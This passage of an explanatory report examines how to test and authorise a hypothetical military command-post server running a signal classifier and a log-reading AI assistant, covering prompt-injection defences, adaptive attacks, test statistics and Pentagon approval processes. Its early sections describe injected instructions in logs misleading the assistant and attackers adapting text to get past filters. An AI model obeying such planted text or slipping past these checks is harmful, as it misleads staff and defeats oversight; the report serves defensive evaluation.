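A filter removes anything in incoming text that looks like an injected instruction. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences, four of them filters. The attacker, a language model, rewrote its text over six rounds, using only the success rates of earlier versions as feedback. On GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, the filter PIGuard stopped all the fixed attacks but only 72% of the rewritten ones.

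Filters also remove harmless text. PIGuard and another filter, ProtectAI, cut the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed by a quarter to a half. The problem could be worse with network logs, which are full of commands and warnings that resemble instructions. The invented network produces 120,000 log lines a day, so a filter that wrongly removes one line in a thousand would lose 120 a day, perhaps including the ones that reveal an intruder. It is safer to mark a suspicious line and keep the original where staff can read it.

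Suppliers' own safeguards can do much better than this. VentureBeat reported that they reduced the success rate per attack attempt from 31.5% to 0.5% when Claude Opus 4.8 was controlling a web browser. But a supplier may run its safeguards as separate programs in its own products, so an assessor has to check whether they come with the copy of the model on the brigade's server, and whether that server has enough memory to run them.

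Developers can also train the model to give the user's instructions priority over anything it finds in the data. This takes no effort from the staff and blocks simple attacks well. In the AutoDojo experiments, fixed attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no other defence. Such a low rate can mislead a buyer, because any filter added to that model would appear to work almost perfectly. Later training for another purpose might also weaken the model's resistance, so the programme should test both the original model and the version adapted for the brigade.

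### Separation by design and least privilege

Some designs prevent untrusted text from influencing any decision. In the hypothetical assistant, one model could write a plan from the soldier's question alone, such as "fetch the logs for relay 7, list the failed logins, summarise them". A second model would read the logs but have no tools. Ordinary code would carry out the plan and block any step that used text from the logs to choose an action.

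CaMeL, a defence that tracks where each piece of information came from, was the most effective of the ten that Ma, Li and colleagues tested. It also reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. The loss would probably be large for troubleshooting, where a soldier wants the assistant to read a log line and then decide what to examine next.

Least privilege is simpler, and for an agent it often means permission to read but not to change anything. Progent, a least-privilege defence, reduced the share of completed tasks by at most 7 percentage points. DRIFT also limits the agent's actions, but it relies partly on a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's request. It reduced the share of completed tasks by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5.

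How a soldier words a request also affects whether an attack succeeds. Ma, Li and colleagues separated requests that specify an action from those that leave the action to whatever the agent reads, such as doing everything on an online to-do list. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, the adapted attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the request was fully specified and 54.2% when it left the action open. "Why did relay 7 drop out at 14:10?" is therefore a much safer request than "Go through the logs and deal with whatever needs doing". Training staff to make narrow requests costs little, but they will sometimes need to make broad ones because they don't yet know what is wrong.

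### Human approval

The software can require a person's approval for actions that could do serious harm. But if an agent proposes 100 actions a day and each takes two minutes to check, someone spends more than three hours a day checking them. People who have approved 99 sensible requests are also likely to approve the hundredth without much thought, so the programme should require approval only for the few actions that matter, such as isolating a relay.

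If the approval screen shows the assistant's explanation ("Relay 7 is compromised and should be isolated"), the attacker may in effect have written what the soldier reads. Ordinary code should instead generate the screen from the actual command and list its consequences, such as three companies losing their link to the command post. The soldier also needs a source of information independent of the assistant, such as the relay's original logs or a radio call to its crew.

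### Limits on actions as evidence

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that injection in an agent with tools is "an authorization problem, not a content problem". On this view, an assessor should worry less about how often an attacker can mislead the model and more about what the software lets a misled model do.

If the assistant's account has no permission to change a router's settings, and the router enforces that, an attacker can't change them through that account, even if they control the model's output 99% of the time. An assessor can check the permissions in an afternoon, partly by trying the forbidden commands. The result also stays valid against a better attacker, whereas Gemini 4 Argon's failure rate rose from almost nothing to 13% when only the attacker changed.

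*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks, across nine set-ups, designed to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in ordinary program code that examined each answer before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

If the attacks were independent, zero leaks in 15,000 would rule out, with 95% confidence, a leak rate above about 3 in 15,000, or 0.02%, but only for attacks like those in the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures in the company's alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". The output check was also simpler than the one the brigade's software would need, because a program can search an answer for a known password, but no simple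 search can tell whether "routine maintenance" is true.

Restrictions can also fail, because a useful agent needs some permissions and an attacker can misuse them. Adapted attacks on GPT-4o-mini still succeeded 7.7% of the time with Progent in place. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* warns that confidence in limits on actions is premature, because researchers have mostly tested them against fixed attacks, the same kind of testing that gave earlier defences their good scores. An assessor should find out what enforces each limit. A file permission set by the operating system holds regardless of what the model writes, but an attacker may get past a limit that depends on a second language model's judgement by fooling that model too.

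The more serious objection, at least for this server, is that limits on actions do not prevent bad advice. A read-only assistant can dismiss an intrusion as routine without exceeding its permissions. Measured rates are the only direct evidence about that failure, though they go out of date. The programme can reduce the harm with a fixed rule outside the model, such as one that raises an alert after ten failed logins in a minute, whatever the assistant concludes.

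The argument therefore holds for actions but not for advice, so the authorisation package needs both kinds of evidence. It should list every tool the assistant can call and the worst thing an attacker could do with each. If the worst case is tolerable, the official can accept a fairly high rate of successful attacks. If it isn't, a low rate today is a poor reason to accept the risk, because the enemy may be better at attacking the system next year.

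For the invented assistant, that suggests permission only to read logs, with no ability to change settings or send data outside the command post. The staff would have to isolate a compromised device themselves, which might take minutes, while an agent could do it in seconds. But the official could then approve the assistant even assuming that an enemy will sometimes control its answers, as long as the staff treat those answers as leads to check.

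### Generative AI and the operational-test manual

The US Defense Department's manual on operational testing of AI, Manual 5000.101, as issued in December 2024, doesn't cover the assistant because it excludes generative AI. It also excludes reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for successful actions. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the emission classifier does. The department said it would update the manual when test procedures for the excluded kinds of AI mature, so a programme should check the current edition before writing a test plan.

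The exclusion hasn't kept generative AI off military networks. GenAI.mil, for example, offers commercial chatbots. Such products are still subject to the 2026 manual on cyber developmental testing, which covers all Department of Defense systems, and to the department's AI tailoring guide, which covers any AI system the department uses or operates.

The tailoring guide takes much of its account of attacks from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. It also cites two memoranda from the Chief Digital and AI Officer, one with interim guidance on using generative AI and the other with guidelines and "guardrails" for governing it, and refers readers to the same office's Responsible AI Toolkit for performance expectations. A programme can assemble a reasonable security case from these documents, but the guide sets no limit on how often planted text may mislead the assistant, and it doesn't replace a trial with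 real operators and a capable opponent.

The manual does not cover the assistant, but the programme could still borrow its test procedure. For the AI that the manual covers, DoD requires an independent set of test data that testers never share with the developers. For the assistant, independent testers would write their own planted log text and keep it from the supplier, who could otherwise train the model to resist those exact sentences. The manual also calls for testers to measure how often a system performs unintended tasks, which is close to a definition of a successful injection.

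Testers need to repeat each test because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If a planted line misleads the assistant in 5% of runs, a single run will miss the problem 95% of the time. Testers would need about 60 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the line work at least once (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95).

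## Testing before the decision

Department of War Manual 5000.103 requires a programme to run cyber tests before every authorisation decision, including later ones, and to give the authorising official all the current results. Completed RMF paperwork cannot replace these tests. The tests run roughly in order from the supplier's laboratory to a unit in the field.

### From the supplier's laboratory to the brigade

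| Stage | Who runs it | What happens to the invented server | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | The supplier, with government observers | Engineers scan the code, attack single components and fix what they find | How the parts behave together |
| Government acceptance | Government testers, with the supplier | Testers check that the delivered version detects an intrusion and recovers in the required time | What a determined attacker could do |
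| Cooperative cyber tests | A government cyber team, helped by the engineers | The team gets passwords and network diagrams and lists every weakness it can find | Which weaknesses would harm the mission |
| Adversarial cyber tests | A government cyber team playing the enemy | The team tries to hide a jammer or an intrusion from the staff | How an ordinary brigade would cope |
| Operational tests | An independent test organisation | Brigade staff carry out a realistic mission with the server while under attack | Anything outside the conditions and version tested |

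Government staff must at least observe all of the supplier's cyber tests. At acceptance, the test team recommends whether to take the product or send it back, so the contract should require the supplier to fix what the testers reject. Testers may not drop a component from the test plan just because they know it will fail. This rule is useful when a schedule is slipping, because the test may show that a known flaw lets an attacker do far more than anyone assumed.

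Cooperative tests make the adversarial ones more productive. A team with two weeks to play the enemy could spend nine days breaking into the network. To save that time, the organisers can give the team a "white card", a written assumption such as "the enemy already controls one network switch and has a copy of the classifier". The team can then spend its time testing the software with planted log text and shaped signals. The test report has to record any white cards so that readers can distinguish what the team was given from what it achieved by itself.

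The manual lists 26 types of cyber test, and none is specific to AI models. Two of them fit the invented server reasonably well. Cyber-electromagnetic testing treats waveforms and antennas as ways into a system and often uses software-defined radios, so it could include transmitting shaped signals at the classifier. Misuse and abuse testing examines unexpected uses of a system, which could cover text planted for the log-reading assistant. The programme has to name both attacks in the test plan, because a team working only from the list's headings could miss them.

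A system needs some form of authorisation before the final readiness review for its operational test, so an official may have to sign before any real user has tried it. An interim authorisation to test is one accepted form and would suit the hypothetical server best. The brigade could then run its trial, and the official could wait for the results before deciding on the full ATO.

### Attacking the server on a poor link

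Under the manual, testers must run the tests over poor links while a cyber team attacks the system. For the invented server, the programme might specify a working link, a degraded link that loses a fifth of its messages, and no link for 72 hours. In each state, testers would record how long the staff took to notice the attack and how long the server took to recover.

Testing the link and the attack separately would make the server look better protected than it is. Suppose its intrusion alerts go to specialists at division headquarters, who usually respond within ten minutes. A cyber test on a good link would count their response as part of the brigade's defense, but with no link, nobody at division would receive the alert.

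The test should also include the moment the link returns. At 5,000 log lines an hour and 200 bytes a line, the server would have 72 megabytes of logs to send after three days. Sending them would fill a 256-kilobit-per-second link for about 38 minutes. An intruder who acts during that time may be hard to spot among three days of old alerts.

### Four sets of recordings

Cyber tests reveal little about how often the classifier is right in ordinary use. For that, testers need recorded signals. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), Manual 5000.101, divides such data into four sets:

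- **Training data** sets the model's weights. Testers may not use it to judge operational performance.
- **Validation data** comes from the same population. Developers use it to compare versions and tune settings.
- **Test data** measures the finished model. Developers and testers share it so that they measure the same thing.
- **Independent test data** stays with the testers. It contains no item from the other three sets, and it includes faulty inputs and conditions that the training data lacked.

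Developers can overfit to a test set without cheating. Suppose they build 50 versions of the classifier, each of which would get 90% of signals right in the long run, and score them all on the same 400 recordings. Luck typically moves each score by about 1.5 percentage points. If the versions make independent errors, the best of the 50 will score about 93%, and the developers will choose it and report an improvement that doesn't exist. Real versions share many of their errors, so the effect is usually smaller, but more rounds of tuning increase it. A fair test of the chosen version uses recordings that the developers have never seen.

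That protection weakens if testers return the recordings that the classifier got wrong, because the developers will naturally train on them and the next version's score will mean less. Testers can instead report the kind of error without sharing the recordings. According to the manual, the independent set should also grow over time.

The rule against shared items still allows near-duplicates. Two recordings made a second apart from the same radio count as different items, but a model that has learned one will almost certainly recognise the other. For the invented classifier, the programme should separate the sets by place, date and individual transmitter. It should also avoid taking the secret recordings from the three contractors who supplied the training data. Testers can check for overlap because the manual gives them access to the training data, while the developers get no access to the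 independent set.

### An Air Force test of target recognition

Testing on unfamiliar data can show that a model is less accurate than its confidence suggests. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate. It Was More Like 25%* (Defense One, 2021) describes an experimental US Air Force model that looked for missiles in sensor data. The model did well with a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. When a different sensor looked almost straight down at several missiles, the model was right about 25% of the time but 90% confident in its answers, according to Major General Daniel Simpson, who blamed the training data.

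This is one official's summary, without a sample size, and AI has improved a great deal since 2021. The confidence figure is still the more worrying of the two, because the model was confident when it was wrong. Showing an operator only high-confidence labels would have made them no safer. Testers should check whether the invented classifier's confidence falls when its accuracy does.

The US military publishes few results like this. *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, by Schmidt, Guertin and Robert, mentions an AI guidance system that failed under electronic jamming after troops had received it, but gives no figures.

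### Measuring the average and finding the worst case

Testers can rarely try every condition, so they often use a designed experiment. They choose a few settings for each factor, such as interference or distance, measure performance at those settings, and fit a smooth curve to estimate it everywhere else. The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), still recommends this approach in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) as a way to get the most information from a limited number of trials.

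Fitting a curve to test results works well for an ordinary radio, but a learned model can fail at a setting between two at which it works, and the curve can hide that failure.

Random sampling gives a sound estimate of average performance without assuming that performance changes smoothly with conditions. For each trial, testers randomly draw a new interference level, emitter position and level of background traffic from the mix they expect in the field. Conditions in which the model performs poorly then appear in the sample about as often as they would in use. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the expected mix matches actual field conditions.

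Random sampling will probably miss a very rare worst case, so testers still need a guided search for it. They should report the results of the two methods separately, because an average would describe neither ordinary performance nor performance under attack. For example, they might report that the classifier failed in 0.6% of ordinary trials, and that a team with a copy of the classifier took four hours to find a signal that fooled it.

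### Why 18 conditions need 5,382 trials

USD(R&E)'s *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a Pentagon web page, acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components. Simple arithmetic shows part of the reason. If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

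To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, testers need enough failure-free trials that a system with a 1% failure rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

That means 299 trials without a failure for each set of conditions. Three link states, three levels of interference and two user workloads make 18 sets of conditions, which require 5,382 trials. If each trial takes ten minutes, with soldiers using the software and transmitters running, the test needs about 112 eight-hour days.

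A very good system would probably fail this test. If its true failure rate is 0.1%, a tenth of the permitted rate, it has a 74% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure, but less than a 1% chance of doing so in all 18 conditions. Allowing one failure per condition raises the requirement to 473 trials per condition, or 8,514 in all, and the same system would still have only about a 21% chance of passing in every condition. The programme should calculate the chance that a good system will pass before it writes the pass mark into a contract.

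The 95% confidence also applies to each condition separately. If the true failure rate were 1% in all 18 conditions, the chance that at least one passed by luck would be about 60%.

Each trial has to differ from the others in something that matters, such as the emitter, its position or the terrain. The classifier examines a million signal segments a day, so testers could collect 299 results in half a minute, but 299 segments from one transmitter on one hillside are close to a single trial repeated, because whatever causes one misclassification will probably cause the same one every time.

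### Fewer trials, with conditions attached

The easiest way to reduce the number of trials is to identify which factors can affect each part of the system. A soldier's workload cannot change the label that the classifier gives a signal. The link to division shouldn't change it either, because the classifier runs on the local server. If a short check confirms this, testers need to vary only the three interference levels in the labelling test, which takes 897 trials that they can run automatically with recordings. They can then use the trials with soldiers to concentrate on whether the staff notice a problem and act on it. A 1% failure rate would be an unrealistic target for that part of the system.

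The mission-based risk ranking can cut the number of trials further by reserving the strictest limit for conditions where failure does most harm. Suppose the brigade needs a failure rate below 1% in the four most dangerous conditions and can accept 5% in the other 14. A 5% limit takes only 59 failure-free trials, so the total falls to 4 × 299 + 14 × 59 = 2,022. The mission owner has to agree to the higher failure rate in those 14 conditions.

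Pooling combines results from different conditions. If testers run 17 trials in each of 18 conditions and see no failures, they have 306 trials, enough to show that the average failure rate is below 1%. But for any single condition, 17 trials rule out only a failure rate above about 16%. If the system failed 10% of the time in one condition and never elsewhere, its average failure rate would be 0.56%, and the 17 trials in the bad condition would show no failures about one time in six. Pooling is therefore reasonable when engineers have grounds to think the conditions behave alike.

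DOT&E also wants to combine data from the supplier's tests, government tests and early field use, which could avoid a lot of repeated testing. For a model that the supplier retrains every month, testers would have to show that older results still apply to the current version.

Combinatorial testing, which the Department of Defense suggests for AI systems, looks for failures that depend on particular combinations of settings. In the invented test, nine of the 18 conditions are enough to include every pair of settings at least once. The reduction is much greater in larger tests. Ten factors with three settings each have 59,049 combinations, but about 15 well-chosen ones include every pair. Testing every pair can miss a failure that needs three particular settings together, and running each combination once gives almost no information about failure rates.

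Simulation saves the most time. A computer could run all 5,382 trials overnight, including ones that would be dangerous or illegal on the air. The results apply to the real server only if the simulation matches it, and counting failures in a few live trials cannot establish that. If a simulation predicts a 0.5% failure rate and 50 live trials produce no failures, the true rate could still be nearly 6%. Testers learn more by sending the same signal through the simulation and over the air, then comparing the classifier's scores, because each trial then provides a measurement even when the classifier labels the signal correctly.

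Validating simulations takes money and time. In fiscal 2025 DOT&E rejected one test plan and one overall test strategy because neither included the resources to validate the simulations it relied on. Schmidt and colleagues report that the builders of the simulator for the F-35 fighter underestimated the difficulty, abandoned the first design and started again. The second version became a model for others, but by the time it was ready, manufacturers had built more than 1,000 aircraft, and the faults that testing then revealed cost more to fix.

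### Random trials and an enemy who searches

All these sample sizes are calculated for random conditions, but an enemy chooses conditions deliberately. Suppose one in every 100,000 possible jammer settings makes the classifier label the jammer "friendly". A test of 5,382 random settings has only about a 5% chance of including one. An enemy who has captured the server and tries 1,000 settings a second can expect to find one in under two minutes. The enemy then uses that setting every time. The radio path may weaken the effect, but the failure rate in the test report no longer applies.

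A larger random sample would still not show how the software performs under attack, so testers have to act as the enemy would. Their report has to state what the team knew about the model, how long it worked and how many attempts it made. If their search for failures finds nothing, that is encouraging, but it does not support a claim of "95% confidence", because nobody knows how the next attacker will search. The official should receive the random trials as evidence about ordinary use and the search as evidence about attack.

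### What the ranges cannot reproduce

The invented server's operational test needs a place where dozens of transmitters can operate while a cyber team attacks the network. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, the chapter on facilities and staff in DOT&E's annual report, suggests that American ranges would struggle to provide this. It calls for more emitters, of more kinds, to reproduce the density and congestion of modern signals, including enemy radars and jammers. If a range could imitate only 12 of the 60 emitter types on the brigade's list, testers would have to use recordings or simulation to judge how the server handles the other 48.

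DOT&E also wants mobile equipment that records what each transmitter on the range sends. Without that record, testers cannot tell whether a classifier's "unknown" label was a mistake or a correct response to an unplanned signal, such as a passing lorry's radio.

Cyber ranges have similar gaps. They need realistic networks to attack and a mix of harmless and malicious traffic. An assistant that finds an intrusion in a quiet test network may miss it in a real brigade's logs. The test office also reports that cyber testers could not test some networks or subsystems, so an enemy could be the first to find any weakness there.

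Simulation cannot yet fill these gaps. Adversaries are developing weapons faster than the United States can build validated models of them. Recent electronic-warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated. The office wants cyber and radio attacks added to the accredited simulations used to judge long chains of sensors and weapons, where a combined attack would do the most damage.

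Skilled people are scarce too. The office asks for more cyber red teams, and for testers who understand systems that exchange data by radio as well as AI-based attack and defence. It also says measuring the risk of AI-enabled systems will take more expertise in software integration and data analysis.

These shortages affect results. In fiscal 2025 DOT&E assessed the testing of 26 systems and judged it fully adequate for 16. Of the systems it could rate, 4 of 11 were effective in operation, 3 of 13 were suitable for use by troops and 6 of 12 were survivable. Survivability problems came mainly from cyber attack. Over the previous nine years, 53% of systems had been effective. The drop to 4 in 11 is weak evidence of a decline, because chance alone would produce a result that low about one time in five.

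These figures cover all kinds of military equipment, so they are weak evidence about AI in particular, but they show that many systems reach operational testing with serious faults. Some never produce enough evidence for a verdict. DOT&E had too little data on the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, a set of systems for the military's own cyber operations, to judge whether missions could continue under cyber attack.

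### The 2025 cuts to the test office

Congress set up the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, in 1983 to give it and the defence secretary an independent view of whether weapons work. On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian posts from 126 (106 of them filled) to 30, and ended its contractor support. In his memo, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), Hegseth wrote that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered the rapid delivery of weapons. He put the savings at $300 million a year.

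Hegseth made the broader argument in a speech that November, reported in Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026): "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The argument has some merit, because while testers spend 112 days on the invented server, the brigade has to find jammers without it. But it holds only if the delay does more harm than the faults that testing would have found, and that is hard to know without testing.

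The office has since recovered some posts and had 45 by January 2026, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. The cyber assessment programme fell from 10 posts to 5 and then recovered to 9, while the land-warfare unit, which would presumably handle an Army command-post server, fell from 19 to 4 and recovered only to 5. Staff told the auditors that they had more programmes to oversee, some in fields they did not know well, and Defense News reports that they pointed to gaps in electronic warfare. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped.

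The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, so staff shortages don't explain the whole drop. The oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 projects on a fast-track route for new equipment, and staff told GAO they feared the services could use that route to avoid some operational tests.

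In a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026) on 12 August, members of the two armed services committees asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts. They complained that the department had supplied no analysis to justify the reorganisation. They also said all the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July, and asked for their return. CBS News reported that Robert Behler, who ran the office during the first Trump administration, had said in 2025 that the cuts would stop it from meeting its obligations to Congress.

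Schmidt and colleagues support automated testing and simulation but object mainly to the timing, because they consider the tools too immature to replace experienced testers. Schmidt approved Manual 5000.101 as the office's director, so he knows the work well but is not a neutral judge of the office's budget.

The critics have shown that the cuts raise the risk of missing faults, but they have not yet shown a case in which a fault reached the troops as a result. The office judged about the same share of tests adequate in fiscal 2025 as in earlier years. That is little reassurance, since the fiscal year ended only four months after the order and programmes had planned much of the testing before it.

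In December 2025 GAO had separately recommended that the department involve testers earlier and test in repeated rounds, using digital replicas of the equipment. The department fully agreed with 7 of the 13 recommendations, but according to the August letter it had not yet acted on any of them.

The hypothetical server might never come under DOT&E's oversight. DOT&E's oversight list is mainly for expensive programmes, those of special interest to Congress or the Pentagon, and equipment that provides a critical capability. Unless the server belonged to one of these, the Army would decide for itself how many of the 18 conditions to test.

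## Deciding whether to authorise, and how quickly

After the tests, an authorising official has to decide, on incomplete evidence, whether the brigade may run the server.

### Four possible decisions

| Decision | What it allows | When it would suit the invented server |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation to operate (ATO) | Normal use for up to three years | The remaining weaknesses are minor |
| ATO with conditions | Use within stated limits, often for a shorter term | A serious weakness remains, but the limits keep the harm tolerable |
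| Interim authorisation to test | Use in a test, for a short period | Nobody knows yet how the server performs with real users |
| Denial | No use | An intruder could get from the server into the division's network, and only a redesign would stop it |

The Navy grants permission to test for up to six months, according to *Unpacking the Authority to Operate (ATO) Process* (Porchia and Finkenstadt, 2025), a Naval Postgraduate School study that draws on 17 interviews with Navy and Air Force staff. The study also found that programmes typically receive conditional approval, so conditions do not mean that a programme did badly. The official may also limit an ATO to one year if the programme has funding for only that year, Carroll notes, because the programme could not pay anyone to keep the system secure afterwards.

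A contractor may assess the controls, but only a government official can accept the risk. That official can also delay the decision by asking for more documents while the brigade waits. Carroll describes this as legally defensible and safe for the official's career.

### What the official needs to see

The security package and the current test results supply most of the evidence. Since 8 September 2026, the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), Instruction 8430.01, has also required machine-readable evidence for software on the department's networks. This evidence consists of files that another program can check, and it covers the software's components, how its developers built it and how secure it is.

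An official responsible for hundreds of systems is unlikely to read every package in full. The most useful page would list the worst failures testers found, how each would affect the mission, and what staff would use instead. It should also separate measurements from assumptions. For example, the claim that operators will check where a signal came from is an assumption unless testers watched tired operators do it.

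### A decision on the invented server

Suppose the brigade has finished its trial under an interim authorisation to test, with these invented results:

- The classifier failed in 0.6% of ordinary trials. Signals shaped by a team with a copy of the model got past it in 30% of trials, against a limit of 20%.
- Planted log text changed the assistant's answer from "investigate" to "routine" in 12% of paired logs.
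- The server ran for 72 hours without a link. Two soldiers identified the ten strongest signals by hand in 13 minutes, against a limit of 15.
- In two weeks, the cyber team found no way from the server into the division's network.

An unconditional ATO would be wrong, because the classifier missed its limit for shaped signals. Another test period could show how the classifier performs in different terrain, but it wouldn't fix that weakness. Denial would leave the staff with only the manual method, which they can keep using alongside the server. The sensible decision is an ATO with conditions, for 12 months:

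1. The classifier's labels may not trigger a jammer, a weapon or any other automatic action.
2. An operator checks the direction of every strong new signal that the classifier labels "friendly".
3. Every six hours, two soldiers search the spectrum by hand for 15 minutes before they look at the classifier's labels.
4. The assistant may read logs but may not change settings or send data outside the command post. The fixed alert for repeated failed logins stays on.
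5. The server may load only model files whose fingerprints appear in the authorisation.
6. Each day the staff compare the classifier's labels with ten known transmissions from the brigade's own radios. If it gets more than two wrong, they switch it off.
7. The engineers retest the classifier against new shaped signals by 1 June. If more than 20% still get past it, the official reviews the authorisation.

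The third condition does the most to make the risk acceptable. It gives the staff four chances a day to find a jammer that the classifier has missed, and it keeps the two soldiers in practice. It also takes two hours of soldiers' time a day (two soldiers for 15 minutes, four times a day). If the brigade can't spare that time, the official should know before signing, because the condition won't reduce the risk if nobody follows it.

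Under the arrangement suggested earlier, the authorising official would sign for the security risk and the commander for the failure rates.

### Permission to connect

The division still has to decide whether the server may join its network. A Department of Defense chart of the CSRMC assigns this step to a cybersecurity service provider, the team that defends a network. The team reviews the risk and checks the most important controls and the required documents. It then connects the system fully or partially, with isolation, changes to the monitoring sensors and a further risk review.

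Partial connection would suit the server in the invented example. The division could let it receive updates and send reports through one guarded connection, but block it from logging in to any other machine. The brigade would lose little, because both models run locally.

The chart also lets the provider's watch officer disconnect a high-risk system. Breaking Defense's *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework* reports a warning from Georgianna Shea of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, that this could accidentally disrupt a mission. The division and the brigade should therefore agree in advance whom the watch officer must call before disconnecting a system, and let the officer skip the call only when an attack is spreading. The hypothetical server could work alone for three days after a mistaken disconnection.

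### How long approval takes

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the ATO process can take up to two years, so software and AI models are out of date before they reach users, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*. Carroll cites a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects, in which timelines ran up to 36 months. Porchia and Finkenstadt give an expected range of 6 to 18 months, with some cases taking 24, but report that the Air Force has approved some software in as little as five weeks through a streamlined route.

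These figures don't all start from the same point. Programme managers count from the contract award, while authorising officials count from when a complete package reaches their queue, so the same project could take 18 months by one count and two months by the other. Carroll searched public and internal government repositories for official timings and found none, either for the whole process or for single stages. Without them, nobody can say how long a typical approval takes or whether a reform has shortened it.

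### Where the time goes

Carroll argues that much of the delay comes before anyone assesses the software. A programme first has to find an official with authority over that kind of system, and there is no central directory of these officials. The Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen. At least one programme at the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, faced a backlog of more than a year. Some programmes go "authorising official shopping", looking for whoever seems least demanding.

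The hypothetical server could plausibly fall under either the official for command-post networks or the one for electronic-warfare equipment. If the intelligence agencies classified the radio recordings as sensitive compartmented information, their most tightly controlled category, the server would also need a separate intelligence authorisation.

The programme then has to find out what the official wants. NIST's catalogue contains more than 1,000 controls, and officials often care most about a few that they rarely write down. Some officials keep their forms on websites that outsiders cannot open. In the firm's survey, more than half of the projects lost time waiting for access to such sites.

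Later stages are slow too. Porchia and Finkenstadt mapped a typical approval and found 17 consecutive tasks in eMASS, the department's compliance database, which take from a few weeks to more than six months in total. Most staff learned of their mistakes only at the final approval, partly because offices follow different procedures and offer little formal training. A package returned for corrections at that point may have to queue again.

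Cautious decisions can lengthen the queue. An official with 300 systems on three-year terms has to renew 100 a year, or about two a week, before considering anything new. If the official had doubts about those systems and approved each for only one year, renewals would rise to nearly six a week, and each would get less attention.

Officials also have little reason to hurry. According to Carroll, they are held responsible for breaches but not for harm caused by delay. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believes civilians died because software fixes were waiting for approval. This is one person's account, without enough detail to check, but the danger is plausible.

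Congress tried to change these incentives in section 1521 of the 2026 defence act. It requires department-wide deadlines, a way to appeal against delays, written reasons for delays, and regular reports to Congress on approvals and refusals. Carroll considers this the only reform that makes anyone accountable for delay. It might also produce the missing timing data. But deadlines don't measure the quality of a decision, so an official under pressure could meet one with a hasty approval or refusal.

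Carroll's analysis rests on practitioners' experiences and a hypothetical drone programme, and the brief calls its breakdown of time by stage illustrative. The Naval Postgraduate School interviews covered only the Navy and Air Force. Still, both studies found inconsistent procedures and unclear expectations, which look easier to fix than a shortage of expert assessors. Carroll recommends that officials publish their areas of authority and the controls they consider critical, so that a programme can put them in the contract from the start.

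A more ambitious recommendation is to have AI agents attack a system continuously once it meets the critical controls, instead of treating the remaining controls as a checklist. That could work well for the server's operating system. In a laboratory, agents could also search a copy of the classifier for weaknesses, but someone would still have to transmit the attack signals to find out whether they worked over the air.

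### The CSRMC's five phases

The CSRMC is the Department of War's broadest attempt at reform. The department criticised the RMF for relying on static checklists and manual work, and promised automated, continuous checks (Department of War, 2025).

| Phase | What happens | At the invented command post |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The mission's owner, engineers and network defenders choose the requirements | The brigade states what the server must do under jamming |
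| Build | Engineers put the security measures in place | They limit the assistant to reading logs |
| Test | Testers try to break the system, with penetration tests if it is high-risk | A cyber team attacks the server on a poor link |
| Onboard | The network's defenders review the risk, connect the system and start automated monitoring | The division chooses partial connection |
| Operations | Defenders watch dashboards and can disconnect the system | The division receives data only when the link is up |

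In the build phase, systems reach "initial operating capability", which normally means that the first unit can use them. Authorisation comes two phases later, in the onboard phase. It is unclear from the announcement what approval covers the early users until then. Presumably they would have an interim approval, but a programme should get that in writing.

Breaking Defense quoted Shea as saying that the construct looked like existing processes rearranged "under a new name without substantial change". She also wanted the build phase to include measurable targets for surviving an attack, which it lacked. Carroll expects the construct to work best for cloud applications that inherit much of their security from an approved platform. Porchia and Finkenstadt report that such applications inherit about 80% of their security controls at the Pentagon's transport command. A server in a vehicle inherits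 fewer, and Carroll leaves open whether the construct will help advanced AI systems in the field.

### Which rules apply now

The department's written rules still include the RMF, although its announcement called the RMF the "previous" framework. Six weeks after the announcement, a policy chart from CSIAC (2025) listed the RMF instruction, 8510.01. The cyber-testing manual of February 2026 also refers to the RMF, and the instruction was still in place in early August. The procedures in Instruction 8430.01, the newest of these documents, mention only "risk management processes".

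Based on the public record, the RMF still applies, because a news release cannot cancel an instruction. The invented programme should follow the RMF, ask its authorising official which CSRMC steps already apply, and record the answer in the package.

### Software Fast Track, Project Gatekeeper and AI-written paperwork

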